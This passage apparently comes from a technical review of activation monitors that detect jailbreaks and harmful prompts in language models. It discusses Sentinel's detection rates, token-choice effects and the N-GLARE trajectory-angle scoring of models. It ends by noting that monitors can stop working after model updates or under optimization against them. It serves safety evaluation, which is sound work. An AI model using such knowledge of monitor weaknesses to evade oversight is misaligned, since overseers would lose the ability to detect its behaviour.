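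Sentinel did much better on three sets of prompts for image generators, detecting 76% to 100% at the same 1% limit. Those prompts resemble its training data, which contrasts descriptions of explicit images with cheerful scenes of home life, so the drop on Labelled is probably a failure to generalize. Reading more layers didn't prevent it.

The choice of token also matters. Averaging activations over the prompt gave 33% accuracy on one dataset, about 60 points lower than using the last token. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead found averaging much more accurate than using the last token. The two studies differ in training data and in whether the model had written out any reasoning, so an operator can't just copy either study's choice.

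Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, use the shape of a trajectory to rate whole models. They record activations before each reply in a conversation and average them within the lower, middle and upper layers. They then find the few directions in which harmless activations vary most. Let r(t) be the part of an activation's offset from the harmless average that lies outside those directions. The turning angle θ compares r(t) with the next step of the trajectory:

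cos θ(t) = [h(t+1) − h(t)]·r(t) / (‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖ ‖r(t)‖)

An angle below 90° means that the activation is moving further from the harmless region. The method sorts the angles by how far along the trajectory they occur, and measures how much their distributions differ between kinds of conversation. One indicator compares the difference between jailbreaks and harmless conversations with the difference between plain harmful requests and harmless conversations. Another measures how steadily jailbreaks differ from the same conversations with ideal refusals written in. The final score averages the two indicators.

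This method couldn't serve as a live alarm in its current form, because measuring progress along a trajectory requires knowing the trajectory's total length. For ranking models, it uses less than 1% of the tokens that red-teaming does, and Lin and colleagues report close agreement with red-teaming within subsets of models. Their full results look much weaker, with a rank correlation of only about 0.1 between score and safety rating across the 35 models with complete entries. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has the lowest combined score in the table but the third-highest safety rating. They compared the method only with red-teaming, so we don't know whether a plain refusal projection would rank the models just as well.

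Operators need to repeat the test when the model changes, whichever readout they choose. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that most studies evaluate a monitor only on the model it was built for. A readout can also stop tracking its target when an attacker or a training process optimizes against it.
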